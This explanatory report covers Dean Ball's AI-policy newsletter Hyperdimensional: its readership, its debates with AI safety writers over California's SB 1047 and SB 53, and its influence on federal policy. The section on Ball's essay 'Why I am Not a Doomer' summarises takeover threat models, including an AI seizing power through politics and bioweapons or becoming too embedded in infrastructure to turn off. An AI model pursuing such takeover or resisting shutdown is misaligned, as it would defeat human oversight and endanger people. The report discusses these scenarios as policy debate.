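# Reception and influence of Dean W. Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional

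## What is Hyperdimensional, and who reads it?

Hyperdimensional is a newsletter about artificial intelligence and public policy. Dean W. Ball, an American policy analyst, launched it on the email newsletter platform Substack on 9 January 2024. Every essay is free, including those in the archive. For most of its life the newsletter has come out about once a week, usually as a single essay on one subject, such as a lawsuit, an executive order, a batch of state bills or a new AI model. Ball drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, and in July 2026 he joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

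On Hyperdimensional's About page, Ball calls his perspective "classical liberal and un-apologetically pro-progress". A classical liberal favours limited government, the rule of law and property rights, and Ball says the state's main jobs are to keep citizens secure, uphold the law and protect property. "Pro-progress" refers to his view that technological progress is the only durable way people have found to improve their material lives. He adds that things decay, so even keeping present living standards takes progress. He also says he is neither a "blind techno-optimist" nor someone who sees no role for government.

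Ball doubts that a state can make sure AI spreads through society in a "beneficial" way, because he thinks nobody knows concretely what the word means here. Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about knowledge against central planning. Ball's position still allows for rules aimed at particular harms. He opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024. A year later, impressed by what newer "reasoning" models could do, he supported its successor, SB 53, which requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

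### Ball's career and the publishing schedule

By the summer of 2023 Ball had spent about a decade in think tanks, mostly managing other people's research, and wanted to write about AI policy full time. In *One Down, Many To Go* (2024), the Foundation for American Innovation's copy of his first-anniversary post, he recalls disliking the "doom narratives" in the debate and fearing that governments would use AI as a pretext to extend their power over the digital world. On 8 January 2024 he lost out on a job he badly wanted, and less than 24 hours later he started the newsletter with 40 subscribers.

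At the time, Ball worked on state and local policy at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. His earlier employers included the Manhattan Institute, another think tank on the right, and people in these circles were the first to hear about the newsletter. The Alexander Hamilton Institute, an educational body with Ball on its board, announced the launch to its followers. He then became a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University. In 2025 he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and after five months he moved to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-focused think tank.

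Ball has made connections on more than one side of the AI policy debate. His *Biography* page, which predates his OpenAI job, lists a visiting fellowship at the conservative Heritage Foundation and advisory work for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be.

Ball probably stopped publishing *Hyperdimensional* while he was in government. One essay in the archive is dated 10 April 2025, and he was posting roughly weekly again from 11 August. The post counts loosely support this. Ball counted 58 posts by 19 December 2024, and Reletter, a commercial newsletter directory, listed 97 issues about a year later. The difference is 39, about 13 fewer than a weekly schedule would produce, and the period from April to August was more than 17 weeks long. Reletter's count may be off, but a break of several months is the simplest explanation. Ball later wrote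 that he did communicate in public as a White House staffer, with a frankness that Washington veterans told him was abnormal.

The pace had slowed again before the move to OpenAI. Ball wrote in *That Untravell'd World*, the June 2026 Hyperdimensional post announcing the new job, that he had recently been publishing two or three posts a month and planned to keep the newsletter going at that rate. He also said its contents would not need approval from anyone at OpenAI. It is unclear how closely he has kept to the planned pace since July. He now also publishes essays on a blog for his OpenAI team, which he opened in August with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026). In November he published *The Silent Consensus* (2026) there, adapted from a lecture at Harvard. Both pieces carry a note that the views are his own, but they appeared on a company's website, so reactions to them are not reactions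 to Hyperdimensional.

### The kind of argument readers meet

In Hyperdimensional's launch post, Ball argues that AI is a "macroinvention", a term he borrows from the economic historian Joel Mokyr for an invention with uses in most areas of life. He says such inventions reshape governments as well as economies. Better ships, for example, made global commerce possible, which in turn required common measures and central record-keeping. He considers the twentieth-century American state, the product of the New Deal and the Second World War, largely a failed experiment that is expensive, indebted and widely distrusted. He argues that private firms have meanwhile grown more capable. As evidence, he cites the cloud computing that let office workers switch to working from home almost overnight during the pandemic, without a government plan.

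From this, Ball concludes that governments can slow technology only so much, and that regulators cannot create "a general-purpose technology that is impossible to abuse". He argues that institutions must adapt instead, and lists questions he expects will need answers: whether the person who misuses software or its maker is responsible, how far the First Amendment protects code, and how people will prove their identity once video is trivially easy to fake.

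The step about abuse deserves scrutiny because people might be able to make a technology harder to abuse even if they can't make abuse impossible. Much of the later dispute over AI safety laws is about how much harder to make it, and with what trade-offs.

Two days after the launch, Ball published an essay on why he does not lose sleep over existential risk, the risk that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The Alexander Hamilton Institute reported that he closed by warning that "ambient, vague anxiety about the future", and the actions it prompts, tend to bring about the outcomes people fear. He made the same argument twenty months later, in an interview recorded in September 2025 with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation and podcast close to the AI safety community. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked how he could worry about the AI transition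 and still oppose most attempts to govern it. Ball replied that his big concern was locking in "some suboptimal dynamic" and so producing the world nobody wanted. He also granted that technological revolutions have not always gone well for people, and said he thought hunter-gatherers had been better off than the early farmers who followed them.

In February 2026 Ball took up the automation of AI research, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. People who worry about existential risk have long treated this process as one of the main ways humans could lose control. The first part of his two-part essay, "On Recursive Self-Improvement", covers the automation itself, and in the second he asks, "What is the policymaker to do?" When he launched the newsletter, he promised to describe AI's risks in "a scientifically and empirically grounded manner", and the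 essay's order, with technical development before policy, fits that promise.

The newsletter's other constant subject is the companies building these systems. Ball wrote in June 2026 that he had founded it on two intuitions: that the leading AI labs would be a new kind of institution, and that advanced AI would become a tool of governance as well as something to regulate. He later added a third, that the labs would shape or even make some of the most important decisions about governing AI. These ideas would give people inside the labs an obvious reason to read him.

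When Ball argues against a restriction, he often sets out its costs. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted an example from "35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do", which Ball wrote in June 2026. Ball argues there that frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability, are very expensive to train. Their developers earn back a significant part of the expense in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay leaves them less time to do so. The data centres now being built also depend on customers all over the world, and Ball points out that no one builds a $100 billion facility to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access". The passage does not weigh these costs against the danger the restriction is meant to prevent, so a reader could accept all of it and still think the delay worthwhile.

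### What the audience figures measure

Ball reported "well over 3,200" subscribers in December 2024. A post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community writes, put the number above 19,000 in early 2026. If both figures are right, the list grew about sixfold in little more than a year. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, had already called the newsletter "popular" in October 2024, when AI policy was a small field and the newsletter probably had no more than about 3,000 subscribers.

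Likes are a rougher measure of readership. In early March 2026, "Clawed", about the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War, received 338 likes within nine hours. That was about twice the lifetime total of any other essay then listed as most popular on Ball's front page. "How I Work", from April 2025, had 166. The first part of "On Recursive Self-Improvement" had 159, and the second part, addressed to policymakers, had 58. "The AI Patchwork Emerges", a survey of state AI law in 2026, had 36. An earlier check-in on the states, from August 2025, had 28 about a month after publication.

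Those last two essays would be the most useful to a legislator's aide. Likes seem to follow the news and general curiosity, and they don't record when a staff member forwards an essay to a senator's office. Subscriber totals count a hobbyist the same as a governor's technology adviser, and they include people who never open the email. The growth in subscribers is also hard to interpret because it spans Ball's time in the White House. Some of the new subscribers surely came because he was a former official and would have subscribed to any newsletter he wrote. Ball has said that the numbers matter less than the quality of his readers, whom he calls "exceptional", but he was thanking his subscribers at the time, so this is weak evidence.

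Some named readers provide better evidence. Steve Newman of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, which ran a conference called The Curve in autumn 2025, sent his own subscribers *The Future and Its Friends* (Ball, 2025), an essay Ball wrote after attending, and called it "a beautiful piece of writing". Another reader, sharing the essay *Where We Are Headed* (2025), valued it for "orientation" at a time when much seemed to be changing. *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), from his employer, the Foundation for American Innovation, listed the newsletter first among the ways he had shaped AI policy. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) described him as "a vocal critic of both the AI industry and the government" and pointed to his Substack. None of these readers writes laws, and Newman and the Foundation both had formal ties to Ball, so their praise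 is weaker evidence than praise from strangers.

### The camps in the debate

The AI safety community consists of researchers, writers and campaigners who think advanced AI could cause catastrophe and want to reduce that risk. Its members tend to favour mandatory testing, published safety plans and some means of slowing AI development if the warning signs become serious enough. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 people signed a statement in 2026 asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included senior staff of the major Western AI labs.

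Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most rules that would slow it. Libertarians often take the same position on a given bill, but because they distrust the state; they would object to a powerful new regulator even if it never delayed a product. Both groups, like many businesses, tend to defend open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. According to Willison, 235 companies signed a letter on open weights and American leadership dated 24 July 2026, including NVIDIA, Amazon and, as a later signatory, OpenAI. Senior people at OpenAI were also behind the statement on pacing, so a person's camp can't be reliably inferred from their employer.

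Voters and budgets influence policymakers more than any of these groups do. State legislators have moved first on AI, partly because Congress has passed little. They want to protect their residents and be seen doing it. Federal officials worry more about competition with China and about companies having to follow fifty sets of rules. Some therefore want preemption, a federal law that would override state laws on the same subject.

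Ball's stated principles are closest to those of libertarians. The AI safety community also has a reason to read him, because he is interested in self-improving AI. That reason was much less obvious in early 2024, when the newsletter first drew wide attention by attacking SB 1047.

State senator Scott Wiener introduced that bill in February 2024. Its final version applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold above almost every model at the time. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents. The bill was aimed at extreme harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. California's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules. Supporters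 thought it imposed modest duties on a handful of rich companies. Opponents feared that it would make developers responsible for what other people did with their models, a particular problem for open-weight developers, who cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. The dispute was largely about whether the user or the maker is responsible for misuse, a question Ball had raised in his launch post, and it soon drew him into a public exchange with Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the AI safety community's most prolific bloggers.

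## How have AI safety writers responded to it?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the Substack newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, responded to one of Ball's essays in February 2024, when Hyperdimensional was about a month old. The economist Tyler Cowen had linked to the essay, *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, in which Ball wrote that SB 1047 would reach startups, force developers to take precautions before training a model and "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". In *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, Mowshowitz wrote that "at least one of myself and Dean Ball is extremely mistaken", as he thought the bill would have almost no effect on anyone except a handful of companies.

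Both men quoted the bill at length, so readers can check their claims against its wording. They were arguing about the first draft, which had no $100 million cost threshold.

### What the first draft required

The draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations in 2024, and any model likely to perform about as well on standard benchmarks. Ball focused on the second test because it applied regardless of training cost. He argued that open-source developers compete on efficiency, and that almost every week a new open model was matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at a small fraction of its size. A startup could therefore come under the law while spending far less than OpenAI had.

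Mowshowitz counted at most three existing models that might qualify: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude, though he wasn't sure about Claude. No open-weight model came close. He wrote that the companies that might have to worry later were Mistral and Meta, "not small start-ups". Ball, in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, pointed out that Mistral was itself a startup, less than a year old and almost certainly with fewer than 50 employees. He also said he was worried about the years to come, which a count of current models didn't address.

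The count looks right, but Ball's argument about the future was stronger. The draft's wording seems to tie the performance test to what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024, a fixed standard that cheaper models were bound to reach. A year later, the Chinese company DeepSeek, which releases its models openly, had used stockpiled and mediocre chips to build what Scott Alexander called "an excellent AI" in *Links For February 2025*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. By then California's legislators had replaced the performance test with the cost threshold.

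The two also disagreed about what a developer had to do before training. The draft relied on a "positive safety determination", in which developers certified that they could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability. Such a capability was one that could help cause the extreme harms the bill targeted. Ball called this the precautionary principle, applied before the model existed. Mowshowitz replied, "I do not see any such rule here." In his view, developers who couldn't certify a model beforehand could train it, keep it secure and certify it afterwards.

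Mowshowitz was wrong about this, and he had listed the duties he overlooked in his own summary of the bill earlier in the same post. Before training a covered model without a determination, a developer had to set up security against theft and misuse, be able to shut the model down and implement all the relevant safety guidance. The developer also could not train the model if there was still an "unreasonable risk" that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. Ball quoted that last duty in his first essay but left it out of the rebuttal, where it would have been his best evidence.

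Even so, the draft didn't ban training without a determination. A developer who met the duties and reduced the risk to a reasonable level could train the model, then test and certify it. Ball's statement that the precautionary principle would apply to "all AI development" was much too broad, since the duties covered only covered models that were not derivatives of other models.

To show that nobody could rule out misuse, Ball had GPT-4 write an email in which a wastewater plant's supposed IT director asks employees to reset their passwords. The model had no way to detect that a hacker might use the email for phishing. The example illustrates a real difficulty in forecasting misuse, but it fits the draft poorly. The draft counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model, and any competent English speaker can write that email.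 Mowshowitz complained, fairly in this case, that critics were imagining a standard under which a product could never help anyone do harm.

Perjury was another point of dispute, because developers would have certified their models under penalty of it. Ball wrote in the first essay that a developer who turned out to be wrong "would be guilty of a felony". In the rebuttal he criticised Mowshowitz for never mentioning this, and said developers risked four years in jail. Mowshowitz had missed it; he described limited fines and court orders, and worried that the bill's penalties were too weak. But perjury usually means knowingly giving false testimony, as Ball acknowledged in the same passage of the rebuttal, so an honest mistake about a model would not normally qualify. Ball kept to his reading anyway, saying he chose to interpret "the bill as written". This was his weakest claim, since a court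 would give "perjury" its ordinary legal meaning.

On open models, Mowshowitz replied that the draft exempted derivative models and that almost all open-weight models are derivatives. Ball found the definition ambiguous but accepted the point for the sake of argument. He answered that an exemption for derivatives is little use if nobody can release the foundation models that people build them from. He admitted that he should have written "new open-source foundation models."

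The bill's text gives the corrected claim some support. It required anyone deploying a covered model without a safety determination to have reasonable safeguards to stop people from turning it into a derivative that caused critical harm. Such safeguards are hard to maintain once anyone can download a model and strip out its safety features. But the problem would have arisen only for models near the frontier whose developers could not rule out hazardous capabilities. Mowshowitz thought that if an open model of that kind could not pass a safety test, the fault lay with the model. Ball said at the outset that he assumed open-source AI is good for both innovation and safety.

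### Reading a bill as written

Mowshowitz objected more broadly that Ball's "maximalist" reading depended on officials enforcing every law to the letter. He borrowed a joke from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher best known for arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone: if the law really worked that way, everybody would be in jail within the week. Under the heading "Crying Wolf," Mowshowitz asked, "What would happen if there was actually a wolf?"

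Ball answered that he knew of no other practical way to analyse legislation. If officials enforce laws selectively, he wrote, "the issue quickly becomes whose discretion is decisive", and politics often influences the people who hold that discretion. Courts narrow bad laws over time, but the lawsuits can bankrupt a young company first. These are good reasons not to excuse a poorly drafted bill by predicting lenient enforcement, but they don't justify Ball's claims about perjury and phishing, where he read the draft more harshly than its words required.

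Ball called Mowshowitz "consistently thoughtful and probing" and recommended subscribing to his newsletter. He said that their "profound" disagreement about existential risk probably explained their other disagreements. He also objected to being seen as an opponent of AI regulation in general, since he had a forthcoming article calling for reporting requirements on frontier models.

### Agreement on transparency, disagreement on preemption

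In November 2024, two months after the veto, Mowshowitz endorsed most of Ball's proposed programme for AI law in *AI #91*, an edition of his weekly roundup. He headed the section "Worthwhile Dean Ball Initiative" and wrote that their approaches had "a lot in common". Both wanted to start with transparency and with building expertise inside government.

Ball proposed that frontier AI companies publish two documents and keep to the commitments in them: a responsible scaling policy, which explains how a company will manage risks as its models improve, and a model specification, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. No regulator would have to approve either. Mowshowitz found these requirements "remarkably similar to the core of SB 1047" and was puzzled that Ball had fought that bill to the end. However, the final bill also required outside audits and the ability to shut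 a model down, which Ball's proposal did not.

Mowshowitz still had serious objections. Ball was more confident than Mowshowitz in expecting machines to surpass humans intellectually within several years, yet he wanted to wait before giving anyone power to act on catastrophic risks. "If not now, then when?" Mowshowitz asked. He also wondered what would happen if a company like Meta filed a scaling policy that amounted to "lol". Ball wanted the law to presume that users are responsible when they misuse a model, unless they could show that it had misbehaved in a way they couldn't have foreseen. Mowshowitz accepted this presumption for everyday accidents, but not for a catastrophe that would have been impossible without the model, or for an AI agent with no user in control.

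By then Mowshowitz was also using Hyperdimensional as a source of analysis. A congressional commission had just recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Ball noticed that the idea appeared nowhere else in the 800-page report and suspected that it was included to test the public reaction. Mowshowitz quoted this passage from Ball when he argued that the recommendation was premature.

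Other safety writers were warming to Ball at about the same time, despite some friction. After SB 1047 failed, Alexander discussed working with the political left on future bills in *SB 1047: Our Side Of The Story*. Ball called the strategy "an unholy alliance with the unions and the misinformation crusaders" and compared it to selling one's soul. Alexander answered that the Western Allies had worked with some unsavoury socialists to defeat the Nazis and had remained capitalist democracies. By April 2025 Alexander was telling readers that anyone familiar with AI policy already knew who Ball was, and asking them to congratulate him on his White House job.

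The most enthusiastic response came in July 2025 and was to Ball's work in government rather than his newsletter. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Mowshowitz praised the substance of the plan Ball had drafted and found it hard to imagine a much better one getting past the people who had to approve it. He worried about its threat to withhold federal funds from states with burdensome AI laws, and noted that it never mentioned AGI or existential risk. He guessed that the plan was meant to prepare for AGI as well as possible "without explaining that it is doing this". A Lawfare writer who spent the following days at AI-related happy hours on Capitol Hill reported that the safety community "generally applauded" the plan. Some in that community thought Mowshowitz had been too kind, and he later agreed that he should have said more about how bad he considered the administration's rhetoric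 and overall direction.

Back at the newsletter that autumn, Ball proposed federal preemption of state AI laws in *Be It Enacted*. An attempt by Republicans in Congress to override those laws had failed in June, partly because many people suspected they would put nothing in their place. Alexander (2025), in *Links For October 2025*, read Ball's proposal as a possible bargain in which Republicans, who mostly disliked state bills about discrimination and other "woke" concerns, might accept some safety rules in exchange for the safety community's support. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued that the safety community should take the deal. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee who now wrote about AI policy, wanted something stronger, especially on outside auditing, but considered Ball's "basic line of thinking" good.

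Alexander later listed Ball's proposal alongside California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as an example of AI safety regulation, because all three would make the biggest companies disclose documents such as their model specifications. Less than two years earlier, Ball had been raising false alarms about SB 1047. His proposal gave safety writers a text they could negotiate over, which probably did more than his courtesy to build his reputation as someone who could work with both sides.

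Mowshowitz and Ball disagreed about one version of preemption, the four-page outline for a federal law that the White House released in March 2026. Ball supported it, but Mowshowitz wrote in *The Federal AI Policy Framework* that he couldn't support even a strong version of it. He saw it largely as a way to get rid of SB 53 and the RAISE Act while offering nothing in exchange, not even a transparency requirement. They did agree about one section, which would protect AI developers and users from government pressure over speech, and Mowshowitz said it heartened them both. Ball's support for the outline is less surprising given his November 2024 programme, which put preemption first and transparency second.

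### Working with the safety community

Ball has also worked alongside people in the safety community. He and Brundage published a dialogue on Brundage's newsletter. In 2025, while Ball was still at the White House, Asterisk magazine announced him, Alexander and Anthropic's Sam Bowman as mentors on a fellowship for new AI bloggers. On his biography page, Ball lists METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute among the groups he advises. Both organisations check what AI systems can do, which he had wanted the government to encourage since at least his 2024 programme.

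These ties show that safety organisations want his advice and that he is willing to give it, but they are poor evidence that he has persuaded anyone about existential risk or been persuaded himself. He has also tried to explain the safety community to his own side. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said "AI doomers" are more at home on the political right than on the left, where he thinks one group of AI critics cannot believe that big technology companies are about to do anything meaningful.

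### The argument over "Why I am Not a Doomer"

In early 2026 Ball returned to existential risk, the subject of one of his first essays, in an essay titled *2023* and subtitled "Or, Why I am Not a Doomer". He said he fully believed that people would build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade, but denied that such machines could take over the world.

Ball first separates intelligence, which he defines as the ability to find patterns in data, from knowledge. A baby with an IQ of 1,000 raised by Aristotle would not invent all of modern science, he says, because most of it can't be worked out from first principles. He then draws on computational irreducibility, the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea that for some processes, no calculation reaches the result faster than the process itself. Ball's example is a dry planet about to get rain. Even a superintelligence could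 not predict exactly where the planet's rivers and lakes would be in 50 years, so it would have to wait and see.

Economies and living cells are complex systems, and learning about them requires experiments, which take time and money. Much useful knowledge is also secret or scattered among many people. For example, no single employee of the chipmaker TSMC has all of the company's knowledge. Ball concludes that taking over the world would involve so many such obstacles that a misaligned AI "would still fail" even without safeguards designed to stop it. He adds that he would support a ban on AI development if he believed, as Yudkowsky has suggested, that an AI could master molecular nanoengineering more or less overnight.

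Critics replied that Ball had greatly overstated what an AI would need to be able to do to seize power. One reader, commenting under his essay, pointed to AI 2027, a much-discussed scenario in which AI seizes power through "basically normal politicking, industrial buildouts, and bioweapons". The scenario does not require an AI to predict the course of rivers. The reader also asked Ball which economically important tasks AI would never be able to do. Humans build the machines that make advanced chips, so a claim that AI could not do so would need its own defence.

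A reply on LessWrong made the same objection at greater length, arguing that an AI need only be better than humans to defeat humanity, not all-knowing or all-powerful. It described a hypothetical future in which AI runs the military, the laboratories and most jobs, and quoted Ball's picture of a future Claude so embedded in critical infrastructure that people could hardly imagine turning it off. An AI in that position would already have money, access and inside knowledge, which Ball expected it to struggle to obtain.

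This is a strong objection. The limits on prediction that Ball describes apply to human defenders as well as to a machine, and the outcome of a contest depends on which side handles them better. His point about experiments is stronger as an argument about speed. If AI has to learn about the world slowly, people will have time to notice and correct problems, and one commenter on LessWrong thought much of the disagreement was about this. But time helps only if people use it to build safeguards, and Ball had claimed that an AI would fail even without them.

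The essay was less dismissive of other dangers. Ball thought that some malicious uses of AI might well be catastrophic, and he admitted that nobody knows how well today's methods of alignment (getting a system to stick to a given set of values) will work on much more capable systems. One LessWrong reader thought this showed a shift in Ball's view, saying that he had once ruled out human extinction from AI and now called it highly unlikely. The same reader thought the reply should be more respectful, because Ball engages in good faith and deserves the benefit of the doubt.

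The reply's author offered to consider softening it but did not accept that Ball had been fair himself, citing a passage in which Ball describes "the tautological pattern of the AI safetyist mind" and accuses many in the community of hand-waving about what superintelligence could do. Another commenter cited harsh political rhetoric that Ball had endorsed on X, but that is weak evidence of how he argues in the newsletter. The passage in the essay is better evidence. In it, Ball names Yudkowsky and describes two of his claims, which readers can check. But he then attributes the same habit of thought to a whole community, many of whose members worry about AI for reasons that don't depend on either claim.

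## Has it influenced laws and policy?

Evidence that Hyperdimensional has influenced policy could take three forms. First, an official report, a witness at a hearing or a law review article might cite one of Ball's essays. A citation shows that someone read the essay and found it useful, but people often cite work that supports a conclusion they had already reached. Second, a lawmaker might credit Ball by name. This is better evidence because lawmakers have some idea of what changed their minds, though they also quote experts to make a bill look respectable. Third, Ball might have helped write the policy himself, which would show that he had influence but not that the newsletter did.

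A similarity between an essay and a later law is weaker evidence of influence than any of these, because AI policy is a small field where many people read the same reports and propose similar rules. Some of them have far more power than Ball.

### The changes to SB 1047

Ball published his first attack on SB 1047 in February 2024, the month Wiener introduced it. In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a Lawfare podcast, Wiener recalls that almost nobody discussed the bill for three months, until a few big accelerationist accounts "had a meltdown about it on Twitter". If his memory is right, Ball's dispute with Mowshowitz made little impression on Wiener, who was best placed to amend the bill. The dispute may still have supplied arguments to the bill's later critics.

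Ball gave his own account of the debate a few days after the veto, in Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues' *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024). He said much of it took place on Twitter and Substack and the conventional press came to it much later, which favoured a newsletter like his. He had also reached a legal audience that June, when he and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote a Lawfare article on the bill's implications for national security.

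But Ball didn't think the early critics had achieved much. He complained that Wiener and his allies would not change the bill's core provisions until the very end, and that "a lot of us felt like we were just repeating ourselves". He called a letter from Anthropic a pivotal moment. The company offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, which Ball described as California's polite way of saying "oppose". Anthropic objected that the whistleblower rules were broad enough to cover janitors, and that a developer could face heavy liability for breaking a procedural rule even if its model had harmed no one.

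The amendments of August 2024 partly addressed these complaints. Developers would have to publish their safety plans and take "reasonable care", whereas an earlier draft had demanded "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. Comparing a developer's plan with its peers' would help to determine whether it had met the new standard. Ball liked the publication requirement and thought it helped to clarify what reasonable care meant. He still objected that nobody knew what it meant for a model to have "materially enabled" a disaster.

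Legislators also met some of the objections about open-weight models. They had dropped the performance test that Ball attacked in February, and Ball acknowledged that they had removed the shutdown requirement for open models. However, anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training) an existing model would still count as a developer and have to be able to shut the model down. Ball remained convinced that the bill was incompatible with open versions of the much more capable models he expected in three or four years. Wiener attributes the changes to feedback, particularly from the open-source community. Ball was one member of a coalition that also included academics, startups and investors.

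### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom's explanation has little in common with Ball's first essay. Ball had complained that the bill would cover small, cheap models. After the performance test was removed, Newsom made nearly the opposite complaint, that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

By then Ball agreed with the governor that size was a poor threshold. OpenAI had just released its o1 models, which improve their answers by using more computing power to "think" when someone asks a question. A model could therefore be among the most capable in the world without using enough computing power in training to fall under the bill.

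Ball found the rest of the veto message confusing, and worried that it pointed towards separate AI rules for dentistry, construction and plumbing. He wanted governments to start from existing law and add to it only when they found a gap in practice, as they might with malicious deepfakes. He called this "conduct-based" regulation, and admitted that the distinction "has not caught on with anyone else except for me".

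Newsom also heard from people who mattered more to him politically, including Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, Democratic members of Congress from California who opposed the bill. Kevin Frazier, the other law professor on the podcast, thought that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had an outsized influence on both the bill's text and the debate over it. Ball probably helped opponents make their case, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the outcome depended on him.

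Newsom has also partly reversed the opponents' victory. In September 2026, amid alarm over incidents involving rogue AI, he ordered new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

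### SB 53

On the podcast, Ball said SB 1047's transparency about safety plans, whistleblower protections and perhaps independent audits were worth saving. He preferred a federal law but said a state could also pass these measures. A year later, SB 53 included the first two. An early version also required annual independent audits, but legislators removed them. Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, though SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

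SB 53 looks a lot like what Ball had asked for, but Wiener doesn't mention him when explaining its origins. Wiener started with the least controversial parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, then added recommendations from a working group that Newsom had set up after the veto. The group included two opponents of the earlier bill. The big AI companies had already promised to test their models for safety, so making them disclose their plans was an obvious compromise. Ball's support may have made SB 53 easier to defend, but the resemblance alone isn't enough for me to credit him with its contents.

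### The AI Action Plan and federal preemption

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the clearest case of Ball shaping policy. 80,000 Hours described him as the plan's main staff writer. He had published Hyperdimensional for about 15 months before he joined the White House, and parts of the plan match positions he had taken in the newsletter. The plan encourages open-weight models, which he had defended since his first essay on SB 1047. It also calls for more work on evaluating AI systems, as his November 2024 programme had. Its threat to withhold federal money from states with burdensome AI laws serves the same end as federal preemption of state laws, which he had put first in that programme.

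None of these ideas was unique to Ball. Much of the technology industry wanted open models and fewer state laws, and a staff writer has to write something his superiors will approve. The plan leaves out any version of the disclosure duties in Ball's programme, as well as the subject of AGI, which he had discussed openly in the newsletter. He seems to have had most success with ideas the administration already liked.

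After the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws without replacing them, Ball's *Be It Enacted* proposed combining preemption of those laws with transparency requirements. The White House outline of March 2026 included preemption but not the transparency requirements, so Ball's support for the outline is poor evidence that officials had adopted his proposal.

Congress has sought Ball's views, and his post of 21 November 2025, "Artifacts of a Busy Week", included congressional testimony. He had left the White House only three months earlier, and that alone might have earned him the invitation to testify. In early 2026 the post had 18 likes, the fewest of any essay on the archive's first page.

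### How private governance would work

Before he went to the White House, Ball had been working on a proposal that did not depend on Congress. In Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action*, from spring 2025, he assumed that the states would act first and designed a system they could copy from one another. It would work like this:

1. A state legislature empowers the attorney general or a commission to license private standards bodies, which must have technical and legal credibility and be independent of the AI industry.
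2. Each body publishes standards for safety and security. AI developers can sign up with one or stay out of the system.
3. The body audits its developers once a year and certifies those that meet its standards.
4. Certified developers gain protection from all tort liability in that state, so people harmed by their AI generally could not sue them for damages. Developers lose the protection if they are reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
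5. The state periodically reviews the private bodies. If it finds one negligent, it can revoke the licence, and every developer relying on that body loses its protection.

Ball wrote that he had come to see tort liability as one of the most severe risks to AI innovation, though a year earlier he had not counted it among the major ones. He also doubted that it makes AI safer. He argued that juries would have to settle technical questions on which top experts disagree, an objection he had also raised against SB 1047. He added that a company that discovers an unlikely but terrible danger has a reason to keep quiet, so that it can later argue in court that nobody could have foreseen it.

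Developers might all choose the most lenient regulator. Ball responds to this concern with a story about two invented companies, Ganthropic and BlopenAI, that share a lax regulator. Thieves use a well-known flaw in Ganthropic's model to steal the data of hundreds of millions of users. State attorneys general investigate, find that the regulator had made handshake deals with Ganthropic, and revoke the regulator's licence. BlopenAI did nothing wrong, but it also loses its protection until it finds another regulator. A sensible company would therefore avoid a regulator with a bad reputation.

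This gives developers a real incentive, but in Ball's story the officials act only after the theft. The threat is also weaker if the state lacks the expertise to spot negligence, and Ball conceded that a federal agency would probably do the licensing better. One reader replied that companies needed some incentive tied to outcomes, because no set of rules could anticipate every risk. Another thought existing safety tests were far from good enough to support a certificate.

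Ball's formal version, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was narrower and offered protection only from tort liability for customers' misuse of a model. The LessWrong post *Liability for misuse of models* pointed out that the state could license and investigate the private bodies but would have little power over their rules and no broad authority to make its own. Miles Brundage found the idea appealing enough to question Ball on the details in *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*.

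### What became of SB 813

California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, a bill built on the same idea, in March 2025. His press release, *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Ball in support. Ball says that asking today's policymakers to imagine how to govern advanced AI is "like asking the ancient Greeks to write a Beethoven piano sonata". The same sentence appears in the Hyperdimensional essay. The press release identifies Ball as a research fellow at George Mason University and does not name the newsletter.

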